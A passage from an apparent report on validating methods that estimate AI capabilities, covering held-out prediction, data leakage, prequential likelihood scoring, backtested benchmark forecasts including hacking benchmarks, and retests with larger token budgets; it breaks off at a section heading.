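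The data covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of predictions as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| What they withheld | Demand ratings | Retrained LLaMA | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
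| Questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

When only questions are withheld, the first two methods perform about equally well, and the third is a respectable alternative. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand ratings clearly lead, and the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the two text-based predictors relied on incidental features of the questions.

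This measure uses only the order of the predictions, so a method that halved all its probabilities would score the same. Halving them would be a serious error in a decision about a danger threshold. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. With whole benchmarks withheld, the gap was 0.037 for the demand ratings and 0.121 for the retrained LLaMA.

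The study provides less evidence about new systems, because each predictor learned from earlier answers by the same model it had to predict. The questions also test general knowledge and reasoning, not dangerous capabilities.

None of these ways of withholding data is meant to expose weak elicitation. To do that, evaluators would have to withhold the results of better-elicited runs. For example, they could fit each method to attempts with a small token budget and test how well it predicts the results of attempts with a large one.

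### How withheld results leak back in

Leakage occurs when a method uses information about the withheld results to make its predictions. This can easily happen by accident with latent scores. For example, a researcher might test whether a published general capability score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicts results on a hacking benchmark. If the index already includes that benchmark, the researcher is partly predicting the benchmark from itself.

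Including the held-out test in an index inflates how well the index appears to predict that test. Suppose four tests are unrelated, so a model's results on three of them don't help predict the fourth. If someone averages all four into an index and uses it to predict the fourth, the correlation is 1/√4 = 0.5. The index therefore appears to explain 25% of the variation in the fourth test, when the correct figure is zero. With twelve unrelated tests, the index would still appear to explain 1/12 of the variation, or about 8%.

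Leakage also favours complicated methods. If a researcher extracts four latent scores from four tests, including the withheld one, a regression on those scores can reconstruct the withheld test's results perfectly. A method with many latent scores would then beat a method with one, even if the extra scores meant nothing.

When a test predicts a withheld benchmark for new models, both the benchmark and those models need to be left out of the fitting. Factor analysis estimates latent variables, called factors, that several benchmarks share, and computes each model's factor scores by weighting its benchmark results. If the weights are fitted on all the models, they partly depend on the results of the models being predicted. To avoid this, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, drops the target benchmark, fits the factors and rescales the results using the training models alone, and then applies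 the weights to the withheld models.

Tuning causes a similar problem. Most statistical learners have settings to choose, and a researcher who picks those with the lowest error on the withheld fold will report an error that is too low. Zhu therefore chose the settings by running a second cross-validation inside each training set, and used the outer folds only to compute the final errors.

Duplicates are harder to spot. A leaderboard may list one model several times, at different levels of reasoning effort, so a random split can put one entry in the training data and another in the test data. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the main result barely changed, but in another data set duplicates could account for most of the result.

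### One score or several

Zhu compares two ways of summarising a model, which amount to two estimation methods. One is a single index, the average of the model's benchmark results, and the other is a set of three factors. The data come from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Zhu used the 96 entries with results on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools.

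Zhu predicted the models' results on each economic benchmark from their results on the other eleven. The single index explained 77% of the variation in the withheld results, and the three factors explained 81%. The factors' mean squared error was 0.037 lower than the index's error of about 0.22, a reduction of roughly a sixth. Zhu calculated a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055 for this difference by resampling the models 2,000 times and recalculating the difference each time.

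Those results come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients. With two methods based on decision trees, the factors instead raised the error, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting, although Zhu calculated no intervals for these increases.

Zhu saved an analysis plan, with hypotheses and pass marks, 59 minutes before capturing the data. The plan did not specify the learner, and the choice of learner decided which method won. Zhu reports ridge as the main result because it had the lowest error with both summaries. That reason is fair, since the tree-based learners had only 96 entries to learn from and predicted worse even from the single index. But Zhu still chose ridge after the errors were known, which fixing the protocol is meant to prevent. The safest reading is that three factors beat one index when the predictions are linear.

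A method's margin also depends on the baseline. Zhu also tried the first factor by itself, and it explained only 11% of the variation. The three factors would have beaten that baseline by about 0.7 instead of 0.037. Release date and model scale, without any benchmark results, explained 46%, so a method that explains half the variation in withheld results may capture little beyond the fact that newer models are better.

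Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor. The standard check compares the variation each factor captures with what it would capture in random data of the same size. The first factor scored 9.53, far above the random level of 1.79, but the second scored only 0.91, below its random level of 1.57. By this test, the twelve benchmarks measure a single factor, with no separate economic one.

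These findings are compatible because extra information can reduce errors in the predictive test even if the structural test finds no second factor large enough to stand out from noise. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information was not specifically economic. If several factors predicted a withheld hacking benchmark better than one index did, that would be a reason to use several factors, but it would not show that hacking is a separate ability.

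Zhu's test was also easier than it could have been. When Zhu withheld one version of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a harder version remained among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test. An evaluator testing whether general benchmarks predict hacking ability would likewise have to withhold every hacking benchmark at once.

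*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares three methods on a much larger set of models. The simplest predicts results from model size. The second uses principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The third, which the thesis calls structured capabilities, uses latent factors that depend partly on model size and allows each test its own measurement error.

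The data were 4,395 models' results on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The thesis withholds each set in turn, estimates the models' capabilities from the other 18, and links those estimates to scores on the withheld set using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it. Each method then predicts the scores of the top 20%. This split is demanding and relevant, because evaluators usually have to predict the results of models stronger than the ones they know.

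The average squared errors, on a transformed scale, were 1.156 for structured capabilities, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for model size. Both capability methods convincingly beat model size, with lower errors on all 19 sets. Structured capabilities beat principal components on only 12 of the 19. About 70% of the gap between their averages comes from a single set, on ordering events in time, where the error was 5.879 for structured capabilities and 10.087 for principal components. Without that set, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

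The abstract claims higher predictive accuracy for structured capabilities, but the thesis reports that the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That figure comes from treating the two lists of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing them set by set, as in step 6, gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, which is stronger evidence but still not significant, so the ranking of the top two methods remains open. The thesis also notes that the puzzles do not assess safety.

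### A test that includes hacking

Of the four studies, only *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) covers a dangerous capability. It deals with saturated benchmarks, on which strong models score almost the same. The researchers asked whether full transcripts of models solving these easy tasks could predict results on harder ones.

They grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, seven or eight models from the previous half-year served as references, with known results on easy and hard tasks. A task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it. Each method then estimated how good a newer model was at the hard tasks, using only transcripts of easy tasks that the model had solved. The hacking tasks came from InterCode and from Cybench, the benchmark Murray and colleagues used in their expert pilot. The other tasks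 covered science, mathematics and coding.

The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and predicts which came from the more capable model. Comparisons among the reference models show how these predictions relate to known differences in ability, and comparisons with the new model then place it on the same scale. The simplest method ignores the transcripts and gives every new model the average score of the reference models.

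| Method | Mean squared error, all four subjects | Mean squared error, hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the reference models | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Simple text features, such as length | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings of the transcript | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| A judge's score for one transcript at a time | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging is the best method by a wide margin in both columns, but the order of the other methods changes. Text features come second overall but last on hacking, where they do worse than the plain average of the reference models. A ranking of methods based on general capabilities may therefore not hold for dangerous ones. This limits what evaluators of hacking or biological risk can conclude from the other three studies.

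Squared error ignores how certain a method was, so the researchers also used a version of the log score. They needed a measure of each method's uncertainty and got one by leaving out one reference model at a time. For each of the *n* reference models, they refitted the method on the other *n* − 1 and predicted the missing one. The typical error is

*s* = √(average of (predicted − measured)² over the *n* reference models).

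They then drew a probability curve, a Student *t* distribution, around the method's estimate for the new model, with a width proportional to *s*. This distribution has thicker tails than a normal curve, which suits samples this small. The method's score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the new model's measured ability, minus the same quantity for the plain average.

In one of their examples, pairwise judging and text features had nearly equal squared errors, 0.12 and 0.14. Pairwise judging still scored higher, 0.39 against 0.19, because it had been more accurate on the reference models and so had a narrower probability curve. On hacking, its average score was 0.94, so it typically gave the measured ability about 2.6 times the probability density that the plain average did.

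The "measured ability" in these comparisons is an item-response score on the withheld hard tasks, not the true capability level that the methods try to estimate. For hacking, these tasks are puzzles with a known solution. The score contains noise, but the noise adds about the same amount to every method's expected squared error, so it has little effect on the ranking.

The test also has some data leakage, because the researchers estimated every task's difficulty from all the models' answers, including those of the models to be predicted. They used these difficulties to score the reference models, then calibrated every method on those scores. Because the leakage affected all the methods alike, it probably did not change which one performed best, but it may make the errors look smaller than evaluators would get with a newly received model.

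The new models were not entirely unfamiliar either, since six of the eight from early 2026 belong to the GLM, Kimi or Qwen series, which also supplied reference models. A harder test used six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Pairwise judging beat the plain average on all six, even with the models' reasoning removed from the transcripts, but this test covered only coding. On hacking, removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75 in a smaller sample of tasks, which is a concern because developers of closed models often hide the reasoning.

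Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025, when developers released the first models in the study that reason at length before answering. The references were models from late 2024 without this ability. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 on five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 on three new models that lacked the ability. Pairwise judging placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 points too low, on a scale where the strongest and weakest models of late 2024 were less than 2 points apart. The hacking tests start in late 2025 because too few earlier models had results on those tasks, so pairwise judging's good record on hacking comes from a period without a comparable change in how models work.

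## Scoring forecasts in the order results arrive

Pairwise judging failed when a new kind of AI model appeared. Evaluators can find such failures only by checking a method's forecasts against later models. Software engineers faced much the same problem in the 1980s. They wanted to know how often a program would fail, but the failure rate changed with every bug fix, and they could observe only when the program next failed. Several statistical models estimated the rate from the times of past failures, and they could disagree widely about the same program. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) offered techniques that let users pick the most suitable statistical model for their own data, without trying to decide which was best in general.

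Their work draws on the prequential approach, which the statistician Philip Dawid set out in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the word combines "predictive", or "probabilistic", with "sequential". Each method has to forecast every result before that result is known, and is judged by how those forecasts turn out, not by how well it fits old data. Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, treats good fit and good prediction as separate properties of a model.

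In prequential scoring, each forecast can use only the results that came before it. Evaluators can refit a method after every result, but they can't change its earlier forecasts. Ordinary cross-validation is less strict, since it may use a 2026 model's results to predict a 2025 model's.

### The prequential likelihood ratio

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a method gave, in advance, to what actually happened in case *i*. Its prequential likelihood after *n* results is the product

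*PL* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Evaluators compare two methods by dividing one method's product by the other's. The logarithm of *PL* is the sum of the method's log scores, so this is the earlier scoring rule applied in time order. When the result is a number, such as a benchmark score, evaluators replace *p*ᵢ with the height of the forecast's probability curve at that number.

Suppose methods A and B forecast whether a model will succeed at three hacking tasks. It succeeds at two and then fails.

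| Result | A's probability of success | B's probability of success | Ratio of A to B so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Success | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Failure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A's likelihood is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 and B's is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.060. The ratio is only 1.4, which is almost no evidence for A over B. Even if B's three probabilities were exactly right, there would be a 35% chance of a ratio at least this high in A's favor.

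A ratio of 20 is much harder to reach by luck. Suppose B's probability *p* for the next task is correct and A's is *a*. The ratio is multiplied by *a*/*p* after a success and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*) after a failure, so on average it is multiplied by

*p* × *a*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1.

If a rival's probabilities are right, A therefore has no expected gain over it, whatever A forecasts. The chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long evaluators keep watching. They can therefore check the ratio after every release without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives the desired answer does increase that risk.

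The number of results needed for the ratio to reach 20 depends on how much the two methods' forecasts differ. If A always forecasts the true success rate of 0.7 and B always forecasts 0.4, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.18 per result on average, and the ratio reaches 20 after about 16 results. If B always forecasts 0.6 instead, it takes about 139 results.

### A ranking that kept changing

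Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, tried ten models on 136 recorded failures of one program. He fitted each model to the first 35 failure times and forecast the time to the 36th failure. He then added the true time to the data, refitted the model, and forecast the time to the next failure, and so on.

Two of the models illustrate the comparison. The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of bugs, all equally likely to cause a failure, so each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. The Littlewood–Verrall model lets bugs differ and treats the failure rate after each fix as random. The prequential likelihood ratio between the two models changed direction several times.

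| Failures so far | Model ahead | Ratio in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Jelinski–Moranda | 1.2 |
| 75 | Littlewood–Verrall | 10 |
| 95 | Jelinski–Moranda | 6.5 |
| 105 | Littlewood–Verrall | 11 |
| 115 | Littlewood–Verrall | 564 |
| 135 | Littlewood–Verrall | 836 |

Someone who stopped after 40 forecasts, at failure 75, would have chosen Littlewood–Verrall, but after 60 they would have chosen Jelinski–Moranda. The ranking settled only after about 70 forecasts, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have 70 results in sequence.

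Jelinski–Moranda collapsed because its estimates kept implying that the program was nearly free of bugs. It estimated the original number of bugs at 77 after 60 failures and at 106 after 100 failures, but the program then failed 36 more times.

Even the final ranking holds only for this program. Abdel-Ghaly repeated the exercise on many other sets of failure data and concluded that no model could be trusted in every case. He suggested combining models, with the prequential likelihood as a guide. One simple way is to weight each method by its likelihood so far. In the hacking example, A would get a weight of 0.084/0.144, or 58%, and B would get 42%. If A then gave the next task a 70% chance of success and B gave it 40%, the combined forecast would be about 57%. The evidence favoring A is so weak that combining the two methods is more sensible than discarding B.

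### Which way the errors run

The likelihood ratio only compares methods, so it can favour A over B by a million to one even when both are poor, and it doesn't show how to improve either. The u-plot, which Abdel-Ghaly also used, is used to assess one method at a time.

For each result, evaluators calculate *u*, the probability the method had given to a result at or below the one that occurred. If a method forecasts a benchmark score with a normal curve centred on 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 60 gives a *u* of 0.84 and a score of 40 gives 0.16. When a method's forecasts are right, its *u* values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 10% of them fall below 0.1, 20% below 0.2, and so on. The u-plot shows the share of *u* values below each level, and for a well-calibrated method it stays close to the diagonal. A method that tends to forecast capability scores too low will have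 too many *u* values near 1, so its plot will fall below the diagonal.

On the 136 failures, both models' plots departed from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. The largest gap was 0.19 for Jelinski–Moranda, which predicted longer running times than occurred, and 0.14 for Littlewood–Verrall, which predicted times that were too short. Abdel-Ghaly could therefore guess, without observing the true failure rate, that it lay between the two models' estimates, probably closer to Littlewood–Verrall's. A third model, by Littlewood alone, had a largest gap of 0.08, which could easily be chance. It also had the highest prequential likelihood of the ten models, about 33 times that of Littlewood–Verrall and 7,000 times that of Jelinski–Moranda.

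A forecaster can have a good u-plot and still forecast badly. Douglas Miller devised a deliberately crude forecaster that estimated the next failure time as the average of the last two. Its estimates swung up and down with every result, but the errors in the two directions cancelled out, so its u-plot was better than those of Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall. Its poor prequential likelihood was apparent at once, and by failure 135 the ratio favoured even Jelinski–Moranda over it by more than a million to one. The likelihood penalizes both steady bias and needless scatter, because either one puts results in the tails of the forecast curves.

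If a method forecasts too low in one year and too high in the next, the errors can cancel, and its *u* values may still look evenly spread overall. Evaluators should therefore look at the *u* values in order as well as all together.

### Correcting a method from its own record

Once evaluators know how a method has erred, they can adjust its next forecast. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, use the u-plot to do this, and report that it improved predictions in simulations. Write *F*(*x*) for the method's probability that the next result will be at or below *x*, and *G*(*u*) for the share of its past *u* values at or below *u*. The recalibrated probability is

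*F*\*(*x*) = *G*(*F*(*x*)).

Suppose a method has made 40 forecasts of benchmark scores, and 30 of the scores were above its median forecast. Then a quarter of its *u* values are below 0.5, so *G*(0.5) = 0.25. If the method now gives a 50% chance that the next model will score 60 or less, recalibration lowers that chance to 25% and raises the chance of a score above 60 to 75%.

Recalibration may make a steady method with a large bias more useful than an erratic method with no bias, because evaluators can estimate and remove a steady bias. Abdel-Ghaly thought a recalibrated Littlewood–Verrall model might beat all the models he had tried.

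The correction works only if future errors resemble past ones. In the first 55 of Jelinski–Moranda's forecasts, 24 of the *u* values were above 0.5, close to the expected half. In the last 46, only 10 were. A correction learned from the first 55 forecasts would have barely changed the later ones, which were badly overoptimistic. AI evaluators would have the same problem with a change like the arrival of reasoning models.

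Recalibration also corrects only forecasts of test results, so it can't remove an underestimate that comes from weak elicitation in every test.

### Replaying the past

Waiting for new models is slow, so researchers often backtest. They pick a date in the past, give the method only the data available then, and compare its forecasts with the results that followed.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of the best models. Each started from one of two inputs, a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. The simplest approaches fitted an S-shaped curve directly from the input to the benchmark score. The others worked in two steps,

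*z* = *cx* + *d*, then score = σ(*ez* + *f*),

where *x* is the input, *z* is a measure of general ability, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted. For *z* they tried two measures. One was the first principal component of the model's results on other benchmarks. The other was its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer.

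The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups of about the same size. They fitted each approach to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then to the first three and predicted the fourth. The final errors below cover only models that set a new record, and are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

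| Measure of general ability | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with the first principal component performed best, followed by release date with Elo. The researchers used Elo for their real forecasts because nearly all leading models have public Elo ratings, while many lack the other data.

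The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 is too small to settle the order of the top two, because few models set records and their errors are noisy. Pimpale and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the test periods lasted only two months. Their real forecasts ran nearly two years ahead, to early 2027. The benchmarks in the backtest consisted mostly of short-answer questions, whereas the real forecasts concerned agents, which use tools and work in many steps.

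Backtests, unlike live forecasts, are open to hindsight. Researchers know how the period turned out when they choose the curve, the inputs and the dates. If the forecaster is itself a language model, the answer may be in its training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a backtest that limits an AI forecaster's searches to material published before the forecast date. Its builders can refresh the questions so that they postdate the models' training data. Across eight leading models, access to this material raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. With it, the best forecasters matched the prediction-market consensus. Anyone who replaces human experts with a language model, as Murray and colleagues did for eight kinds of cyberattack, could check the simulated panel this way before relying on it.

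### A forecast for January 2026

In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They made two versions. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple scaffolding, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results, in which the same model solved 62.2%. For January 2026 they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. They warned that both could be too low, because newer models were learning to use extra computation while answering and their method did not account for this.

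Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest scores at the start of 2026. The high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. This is less than the typical backtest error of 9.5 points, but the researchers had feared the forecast would be too low. The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies only to new models running in the same simple scaffolding, so a higher score with a better set-up doesn't refute it.

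In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit that cast doubt on the benchmark itself, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed the tests on those 82 would score 83.6%, less than the forecast. To score higher, it would have to pass some faulty tests, either by luck or because it had seen the expected answer. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

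None of this changes the forecast's score, because Pimpale and colleagues predicted the published number, and evaluators who excuse a miss after learning its cause will end up excusing most misses. But the benchmark's flaws do make it harder to judge from the miss how well the method estimates coding ability. Faulty tests push scores below true ability and memorized answers push them above it, so a 6-point error could come from the method, the benchmark or both, and a perfect forecast would have been just as ambiguous.

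The Cybench forecasts are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. For January 2026, the researchers predicted 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high. The gap is much smaller than on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. If so, a trend fitted to those early results reflects elicitation effort as well as model ability, and it will underpredict later scores once people try harder.

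### Trends and experts that ran low

AISI's estimates of progress in hacking show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task AI systems could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded both trends. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. Starting from there, task length would reach 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every 8 months, and 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

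Revising a trend when new results arrive is good practice, and the later estimate was closer. In prequential scoring, though, the November trend's errors still count after the revision, and the February trend is scored only on results after February. Counting the later results as two independent failures would also be a mistake, because the same few models exceeded both trends. The comparison is fair only if the token budget stays fixed, because a larger budget gives longer horizons.

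Experts have made similar errors. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and security experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most of the experts did not expect an AI system to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting before 2030. The institute reported that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

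The same experts' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained abilities such as this one. Evaluators can score the forecast about the test, but they have no comparable way to score the 1.5% estimate. The experts predicted the test result would come later than it did, which gives some reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI is improving. This error is much weaker evidence about how well they understand epidemics.

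The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about a much broader ability, AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Those forecasts may not be scorable for decades. Narrower forecasts by the same kinds of people can be scored sooner. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

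Progress was faster than forecast in all these cases, but that is weak evidence for raising every forecast. AISI's trends and the experts' dates may have missed for the same reason, an unexpectedly fast period of progress, and 46 experts who miss the same event count as only one result. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast. A modest upward correction seems reasonable for trends in hacking ability. For other subjects, there are too few results to tell how large the correction should be.

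### How many results a ranking needs

To see how thin it is, take two methods scored on the same cases. For each case, subtract one method's score from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation *s* and their true average is *d*, the number of independent cases needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the average difference in Brier score is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15, then *n* = 7.84 × 56.25 = 441 cases. Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the number of cases needed, to 1,764. With 100 cases, the smallest difference evaluators could reliably detect would be about 0.042.

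The word "independent" matters a lot here. Models from the same family have similar training, so if a method beats its rival on one of them it will probably do so on the others. With *m* models per family and a correlation ρ between their score differences, *N* models are worth only

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty models in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 40/3, or about 13. Evaluators could then reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more, six times the difference in the example. To get the equivalent of 441 independent cases they would need 1,323 models.

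Adding tasks helps less when results from the same model are correlated. Suppose evaluators give each of 40 unrelated models 200 tasks, and the score differences on any one model's tasks have a correlation of 0.1. The 8,000 results then carry as much information as about 383 independent results. Even with unlimited tasks per model, the total cannot exceed 400, because each model is worth at most 1/0.1 = 10 independent results. A ranking based on thousands of task results from a handful of models is therefore much less certain than it looks.

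Detecting a large difference takes far fewer cases. On the hacking tasks in the saturation study, for example, pairwise judging had less than a fifth of the squared error of the plain average. In most of these studies, the difference between the best two approaches is too small to detect in a small sample.

### Reporting the best of many

The calculation so far assumes that evaluators chose the two methods in advance. More often they try many and report the best one. If 20 methods are no better than a baseline and each has a 5% chance of appearing significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

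The winning method's score also overstates its accuracy. Suppose 20 equally accurate methods each face 100 independent cases, their scores on individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.15, and their errors are unrelated. Each method's average score then has a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015. The best of the 20 averages is expected to be 1.87 standard errors, or 0.028, better than that method's true mean score. That is more than the 0.02 difference that took 441 cases to detect. Methods that share data make similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

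The same caution applies to the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues. They compared six approaches on only a few record-setting models, so the winner's 8.2-point error probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The approach they used came second, with an error of 9.5 points. That figure may be a little less misleading, because they chose the approach partly for the availability of its data.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% significance level by the 20 comparisons raises the number of cases needed from 441 to about 840. If evaluators use prequential likelihood ratios, the ratio a method must reach against a common baseline rises from 20 to 400. Either correction works only if evaluators report how many methods they tried, including those they abandoned early.

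A simpler remedy is to choose the method that scores best on the results so far, fix its settings, and count only its forecasts of results that arrive afterwards. Luck in the earlier results then can't raise its score. This takes time, because a method that wins a backtest today starts with no live forecasts scored.

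## Comparing estimates with later outcomes

Held-out prediction and prequential scoring both grade methods on proxy tasks. Evaluators can also wait for a later outcome, meaning evidence that arrives after an estimate and is closer to the target than the original tests. Someone may retest the same model with better tools, run a costly study with human participants, or discover that an AI system was involved in a real attack. Outcomes closer to real harm are more relevant, but they also depend on more factors besides the model's capability, such as its users' skill and the defences against it.

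### The same model, tested harder

In a retest, evaluators keep the model and the tasks and change only the elicitation. Capability is the most a model can do, so a higher score shows that the earlier estimate was too low, but an unchanged score doesn't show that it was right. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

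AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had an 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the leading models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 40-minute figure is still correct for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but as an estimate of what the model can do, it was too low by a factor of at least six.

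Retesting with more tokens is cheap. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project between AISI and the security company Irregular, AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a retest that stopped at 10 million would have missed those successes.

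A fixed token budget also affects some models more than others. AISI found that an AI system uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. The budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are the ones that distinguish the strongest models. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low budget would make the strongest models look closer to the others in item-response scores than they are.

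In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget, replaced old parts of long histories with summaries, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. Larger budgets improved scores on most benchmarks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

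A plateau like this may mean that the models reached their limit or that the test's rules limited their scores. Repeated submissions improved results on all five non-hacking benchmarks. An evaluator who added tokens but still allowed only one submission would have seen smaller gains and might have concluded that the models could do no better.

Generous test rules can cause the opposite error, a score higher than real users could reach with the model. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether it was correct. This feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, but a novice writing a laboratory protocol gets no such feedback. A higher score shows that an earlier estimate was too low only if a real user could have the same set-up.

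### When a retest changes nothing

METR (2026) found no clear gain from rerunning its tasks with the developers' own coding tools, after sceptics had suggested that its general-purpose scaffolds held models back. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

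These results make one explanation for an underestimate less likely, but they don't confirm METR's horizons. How reassuring they are depends on how likely the new tools were to reveal a hidden ability. Suppose there was a 40% chance before the retest that a model could do much more than its score suggested. If the retest had a 50% chance of revealing such an ability, an unchanged result lowers the 40% to 25%. If the retest had only a 10% chance, the 40% falls to 37.5%.

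METR gives some reasons to think the tools could have performed better. People mostly use them interactively, checking the work as it proceeds, but METR's tasks require a model to work alone. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

### Changes that are not retests

A published estimate can change without any change in elicitation. When METR moved to its larger task suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR (2026) attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. When METR (2026) corrected the regularization mistake, only the analysis changed. Neither revision shows that anyone had under-elicited a model.

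A newer model's success doesn't show that an estimate for an older model was wrong. AISI's study of simulated networks separated the effect of a larger token budget from the effect of a newer model. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which shows that the estimates at 10 million were too low. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That rise reflects progress between models, so it is evidence only against forecasts of slower progress.

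### Ranking two methods with a retest

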